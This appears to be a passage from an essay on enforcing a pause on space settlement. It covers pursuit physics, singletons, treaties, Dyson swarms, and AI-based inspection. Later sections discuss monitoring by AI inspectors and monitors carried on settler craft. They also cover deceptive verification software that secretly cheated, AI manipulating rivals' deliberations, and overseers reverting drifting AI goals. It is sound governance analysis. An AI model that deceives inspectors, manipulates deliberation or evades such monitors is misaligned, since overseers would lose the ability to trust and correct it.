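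Pursuers lose their advantage if the early leaver is fast. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the early leaver would reach the same star in about 11 years, and even a craft at light speed would have to leave within 14 months to arrive first. A technologically immature early leaver is therefore much easier to catch than a mature one.

Pursuers who arrive late would have a harder task, because the defender's advantage in Hanson's model would then favor the settlers. If the settlers could take a planet apart as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed to take apart Mercury, a reprisal that arrived only a few decades after them might face a colony with a planet's resources. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, but the attackers would not gain its resources, and settlers who were still traveling could dodge such weapons by moving unpredictably.

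A threat of reprisal is therefore only as credible as the home government's willingness to spend resources on an attack that gains it nothing. Forethought describes a similar problem between galaxies, where news of a violation could take millions of years to arrive and each neighbour might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. The essay concludes that any enforcement has to prevent violations.

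Early leavers might also get away for good. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) considered what happens when the authorities pursue criminals through space, or when powerful groups try to restrain weaker ones. They expected competing groups either to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand massively and claim as many resources as possible. They argued that any spacefaring group of reasonable size could do either relatively easily, if it could keep expanding its manufacturing as it reached new resources and could copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Because the universe is expanding, a group with a large enough head start can settle galaxies that its pursuers can no longer reach. Sandberg notes that this can be true even if the group expands more slowly than its pursuers.

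A pause rules out sending police probes ahead of a fugitive, because occupying the stars first is itself a form of settlement. The parties could exempt craft that only stand guard, but everyone would then have to trust whoever controlled those craft.

### A pause in a world that has stopped growing

Growth at today's rate could not last through a long reflection. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use doubled every fifteen years, along with the economy, it would reach the Sun's full output in about 660 years. More than nine-tenths of a 10,000-year reflection would come after that. Greater efficiency could keep the economy growing longer, but not for the whole 10,000 years, because doubling every fifteen years would multiply it by about $10^{200}$. The pause would also bring the limit closer by keeping everyone away from the resources of other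 stars.

A pause is therefore easiest to keep in its early years, while technology is still improving. Anyone who leaves then risks being overtaken by faster craft, and the most competitive settlers have their own reasons to stay. When growth slows, Hanson's results imply that these settlers will want to go. Once engines stop improving, $v_2$ equals $v_1$, so the left side of Sandberg's condition is zero and a faster trip can no longer make up for any delay. The home economy may also be no richer by the time it has to send a reprisal.

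A static world would make a pause easier to enforce in one way, because nobody could surprise the enforcers with a new engine. They would know what a launch requires and could watch for the preparations. But they would have to keep watching for thousands of years, and anyone who evaded them would leave at close to the highest speed physics allows.

Forethought suggests that it may be desirable to delay expansion until humanity is near technological maturity, when people will better understand the dangers settlers could create. This is a good reason to wait, but waiting that long means holding everyone back until about the time when, according to Hanson, reprisals stop being a credible threat.

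A much shorter reflection, with AI doing most of the intellectual work, might end before growth slows. But AI could also make the economy grow much faster. If the economy doubled every two weeks, as Hanson thought possible, and energy use somehow kept pace, people would be using all of the Sun's output in less than two years.

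## Keeping a pause through a single authority or with the help of AI

A single authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could stop launches, so nobody would have to chase those who left early. Preventing a race for the stars is one of the reasons Bostrom has given for wanting a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) lists such a race among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, and cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton.

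### The argument for a single authority

Bostrom (2004) gives the reasoning in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves at will. Minds that give up play, art and perhaps even consciousness to work harder would gradually outcompete the rest. A country could tax them and subsidize the others, but it would then produce less than rivals that did neither. Selection between countries would then favor those that restrained themselves least. Only an authority without rivals escapes this, because there is no higher level at which selection could act against it.

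A national ban on launches has the same weakness. If a country stops its own people from settling space but cannot restrain other countries, those countries can still settle it.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is very broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that spreads because its followers give one another preferential treatment. His claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore close to true by definition, since almost any arrangement that could do so would count as one, and the claim does not show that humanity needs a world state. Some of these arrangements would keep a pause much better than others. A moral code of that kind works by withholding favors from those who break it, and settlers who have left for good may not need any. To keep a pause, it would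 have to influence the people who build and fuel the settlers' craft.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, separates some of the possibilities that Bostrom groups together. Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, asks how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the historical example. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because their land fed more people, although early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. A world government ($W$) might prevent such a future. So might strong coordination among many parties ($M$), or a defensive advantage ($D$) so great that people could safely ignore their competitors. If nothing else could prevent it, then

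$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M).$$

Someone who gives each of the three a 50 percent chance of being missing must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future.

A pause is harder to secure because a defensive advantage does not help maintain it. People who can defend their territory against anyone can live as they like, including those who leave before the pause ends. Without the last factor, the lower bound on the chance that the pause fails rises to 25 percent.

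### Detecting launches and outlasting the pause

An authority would have to detect a launch during preparation, because a fast craft is so hard to catch. At first, energy use would reveal the preparations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses six hours of the Sun's output for about 1.5 billion probes, or 14 microseconds of output per probe. One probe would therefore take about nine years of humanity's present energy use, which nobody could hide today. An economy that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect that much energy in about 14 thousandths of a second. Inspectors who looked only at energy use would then miss the launch, so they would also have to watch factories and launch sites.

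They would also need access to everywhere people live. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A pause that applied only to other stars would therefore be hard to enforce if settlements on Mars or in the asteroid belt governed themselves.

The authority must then survive until the reflection ends. A 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a risk of collapse below about 0.1 percent per century. For a million years, the limit is about 0.001 percent per century, and for a ten-year pause it is about 1 percent per year. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. A million years would be long enough for a pause, but if the government then broke up without an agreement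 on how to settle space, Hanson's race would start at that point.

Bostrom hoped that a singleton could avoid this by postponing wide settlement until it knew how to keep its settlers loyal. The singleton would then have its own reason to pause, whether or not anyone was reflecting on morality.

### Whether the authority would ever let go

In his 2021 attack on the long reflection, Hanson argued that enforcing such a pause would require too much power. Small local choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guards against a few catastrophes, such as nuclear war or pandemics. He also feared that the pause might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending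 the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

Much of this criticism applies better to a freeze on all of society than to a ban on launches. Hanson allowed that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and interstellar flight is one such area. But enforcing even this ban would become more intrusive as the economy grew, because more people would control enough energy to launch something.

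Defenders of the long reflection can reply that it needs to prohibit only steps that nobody could ever reverse. In comments on the EA Forum, Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much people are willing to spend and coordinate. If they are willing to do enough of both, he argued, it is unclear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. His point is reasonable for changes in customs or institutions but weaker for space settlement, because no amount of spending would let pursuers catch settlers with a large enough lead.

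Another reply is that even a pause that never ended might be better than a race that destroyed most of what people value. Hanson disagrees, preferring an unconstrained "Age of Em", his name for a future dominated by computer emulations of human brains, to an eternal long reflection. He thinks that future would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does, and he is not very confident that constraints adopted after a long reflection would improve it. The dispute is therefore partly about values, so evidence about enforcement can't fully settle it.

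The danger of an endless pause can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Let $s$ be the chance that the pause never ends, and suppose that an endless pause is worth almost nothing compared with settling space well. With $p$, $\Delta$, $L$ and $D$ as before, waiting is better when

$$(1-s)(p+\Delta)(L-D) > pL.$$

If the delay is short compared with $L$, the pause is worthwhile only if $s$, its chance of becoming permanent, is less than $\Delta/(p+\Delta)$. If the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent without a pause and 51 percent with one, this limit is about 2 percent. If reflection raises the chance to 60 percent, the limit is about 17 percent.

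An expiry date would help with the veto that worried Hanson. If the pause lapsed unless a large majority renewed it, a small group could not keep it going. But the authority would still control the inspectors and weapons, and might refuse to give them up. Bostrom warned that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. A bad one would also have no neighbors to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more secure. A pause would add to this danger by stopping people from leaving for space, their only remaining way out.

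### Control of the Sun

A single authority might also arise without anyone planning to enforce a pause. Jordan Stone, in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, describes three points at which one party could take control of humanity's future. It could dominate Earth with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody does, a party could dominate the solar system with a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If competition still continues, control of the galaxy could go to whoever expands first. Stone thinks the contests for Earth and the Sun matter most, and regards a contest for the galaxy as a failure because it would bring conflict and waste.

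A small lead in building a swarm could become decisive, because collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last 4 of 31 years. Stone calculates that a party's collecting area might grow 80-fold in four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade the rival's. With a large enough energy advantage, it could destroy the rival's equipment with lasers or missiles.

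The same weapons could stop anyone from leaving. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could enforce a pause on everyone else, but would also be better able than anyone else to break it.

Stone expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take between 20 and 60 years. The estimate of the duration rests partly on unpublished modelling, and Stone conceded in the comments that the essay does not justify it well. One commenter thought the estimate far too long, arguing that a space colony with a billion kilograms of equipment could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years if it doubled in size every month.

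The commenter also questioned the first mover's advantage. Anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, and would not do nothing for a year while a competitor grew. Stone replied that a party losing the race on Earth might switch to space and overtake the leader there. Another commenter suspected that growth on Earth would decide the race before anyone needed a swarm. If so, the prospects for a pause depend mainly on how AI changes the balance of power on Earth.

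### Agreement without a world government

Rivals sometimes share a commons without a government above them. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited the number of licenses in the 1970s and drew lots for numbered fishing spots. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. A treaty on space could similarly divide the stars before anyone left, which would give weaker parties a reason to wait. But the treaty would be harder to enforce, because a party that left early would never have to face the others again, whereas a fisher who cheats has to face them the next morning.

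Assadi also discusses a proposal for climate treaties under which countries would deposit large sums and lose them if they broke the rules. Such deposits would give governments a strong reason to watch their own citizens, but they would not deter a group that was ready to abandon everything it owned on Earth.

A treaty could require less than a full pause. The parties could keep competing but agree that the competition will not determine what they eventually do with the territory. AI systems would earn money, defend their owners and perhaps send out craft, while people at home took their time to think. The colonies would hold their territory and wait for instructions. A full pause is the special case of this arrangement in which people finish thinking before the competition starts.

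Waiting under such a treaty would lose only about a billionth of the value per year if resources last a billion years. If the parties also agreed in advance who would get the nearby stars, slow thinkers would have much less reason to hurry.

Rivals would have to agree early, though, because they are most likely to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will come out ahead. If AI speeds up competition but people still deliberate at their usual pace, one side may have won before they settle anything. A quick, minimal treaty might guarantee each side a share and leave everything else for later.

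Protecting shares in this way would remove a competitive check on bad reasoning. Today, a community that reasons badly tends to lose ground to better-informed ones, but under the treaty it would keep its share of the galaxy whatever it concluded. A ban on early departures would also not stop one side from using AI to manipulate the other's deliberations, since that requires no launch.

### AI inspectors

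AI could make either a treaty or a world government easier to enforce. AI systems could continuously track every large shipment of fuel and compare telescope images with declared flights. They would have to be very reliable, because one successful launch can end the pause. If they catch 99 percent of attempts, the chance that they catch all of 100 independent attempts is only 37 percent. Good inspection should also deter people from trying, so there might be far fewer attempts.

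Each party would have to believe that the inspectors report honestly, even if a rival helped build them. As an example of how hard this is to check, Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked correct but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much data it analyzed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

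That program was ordinary code that experts could read. Some futurists expect advanced AIs to prove their good faith by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts that this would work if those AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, whose code might be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us. Rivals might do better to give the AI a small role, such as searching for suspicious activity. Human inspectors from several parties could then check the evidence with their own simple instruments.

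### Monitors that travel with settlers

If nobody can punish violations in time, enforcement has to prevent them, and the enforcer may have to travel on the craft. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2004 that a singleton could give all its settlers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that their offspring must share the desire. The checks on each new generation would improve with technology, until the chance of defection approached zero.

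For this to work, the chance of defection has to fall faster than the number of craft grows. If the number of craft doubles each generation while each one's chance of defecting halves, the expected number of defections stays the same in every generation, and over enough generations some craft will defect. Even a very low rate may be too high at the start. If there are 1.5 billion craft and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, the chance that none defects is about 22 percent. A single defector might not be a disaster if loyal neighbors could contain it, but it could be if it was the first to reach an empty galaxy.

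The monitor would also have to recognize a violation in circumstances nobody foresaw, and be strong enough to stop the crew without help from home. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI trained to behave well in familiar situations will do so in very different ones. A narrow rule would be easier to apply than a full account of human values. For example, the monitor could allow settlers to build and defend a base, but prevent them from launching more craft without permission.

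If such monitors worked, humanity could claim territory while it was still reflecting, leaving less for anyone who left early. Somebody would still have to control the permission, and if a single government did, the monitors would extend its authority from Earth to the galaxy. Requiring several parties to consent would reduce that danger but give each of them a veto like the one Hanson feared.

### Institutions that do not drift

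A pause lasting thousands of years needs institutions that keep their purpose after their founders have died. Assadi, drawing partly on a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on artificial general intelligence and lock-in, explains how AI might provide them. An AI need not age or die, and it can correct copying errors in its goals, as Shulman's settlers would. If its goals drift anyway, its overseers could restore it to an earlier state.

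Exact copying also preserves any mistakes in the goals, so the founders would have to get the goals right before the reflection that was supposed to improve them. They could make this easier by giving the institution only a limited task, such as preventing launches until a certain date or until people had followed an agreed procedure. Even then, the AI would have to tell whether people had really followed the procedure or somebody had rigged the result.

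An AI can change as it learns, even if it is copied without errors. Bostrom warned that growth, new abilities and new combinations of mental parts could all change a mind's goals. Preventing this completely might require a society that banned experiments and reorganization, which he thought undesirable in itself. He suggested safety pacts, in which people choose trusted overseers who can undo changes to their minds that they would not have approved beforehand. An AI institution could have such overseers too, but they would have to stay trustworthy for as long as the pause lasted.

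A short pause avoids much of this difficulty. If AI could complete the kind of reflection that *For A Deep Reflection* proposes within a few years, the same people might oversee the AI throughout, and they could compare its conduct with what they had intended.

### Cheaper secrets

AI would help those trying to leave early as well as inspectors. A secret project now needs many workers, any of whom might expose it. If each of 1,000 workers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the project has a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew about the project, the chance would be about 1 percent.

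Distance and ordinary business could hide the rest. Stone suggests that someone could pass off the beginnings of a Dyson swarm as an asteroid mine. The swarm's collectors might be only millimeters thick and almost invisible edge-on, or operate on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives such a plan only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. A commenter objected that the technology hardly exists and that developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo program, too large to keep secret. That objection is strong while the industry is small. But once mines and factories in space are common, an early leaver could buy most of what it needs, and inspectors would have to find one suspicious project among many innocent ones.
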